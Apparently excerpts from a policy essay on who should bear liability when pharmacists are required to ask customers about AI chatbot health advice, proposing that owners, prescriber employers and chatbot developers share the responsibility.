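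Blaming the pharmacist might be acceptable if it made customers safer, which it does only when the pharmacist has the time, information and power to carry out the duty. Suppose a regulator requires pharmacies to ask every nonprescription customer about AI advice. In an average pharmacy from the Finnish study, a 20-second question would take almost six hours a week. If the owner pays for only two more hours, staff can ask about a third of the customers. But if the till won't complete a sale until someone ticks "AI advice discussed", every customer will be recorded as having been asked. The regulator then sees full compliance, and if a customer is harmed, the tick is evidence against the pharmacist.

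If the complaint is accurate, Wan's January appointment went ahead without the information needed for the check. The US weight-loss website overruled its own clinician, who didn't have the power to make the decision stand.

Whoever writes a duty should therefore also make someone responsible for each of these conditions. Pharmacy owners control staffing, so they should be responsible when pharmacists lack time. Companies that employ prescribers should have to record every refusal they overturn and explain why. A pharmacist who asked suitable questions and recorded the answers should not be liable for what a customer concealed. Pharmacists would still be liable for their own carelessness. Patients need this because fear of liability is one reason professionals ask questions.

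Developers can supply some of the missing information. When a chatbot tells users to "ask your pharmacist", it gives work to someone who isn't paid by the developer and hasn't seen the conversation. The developer could have the model offer a short summary for the user to show at the counter, listing the product, dose, planned duration, and the illnesses and medicines the user mentioned. The pharmacist could then spend those 20 seconds asking about anything missing from the list.
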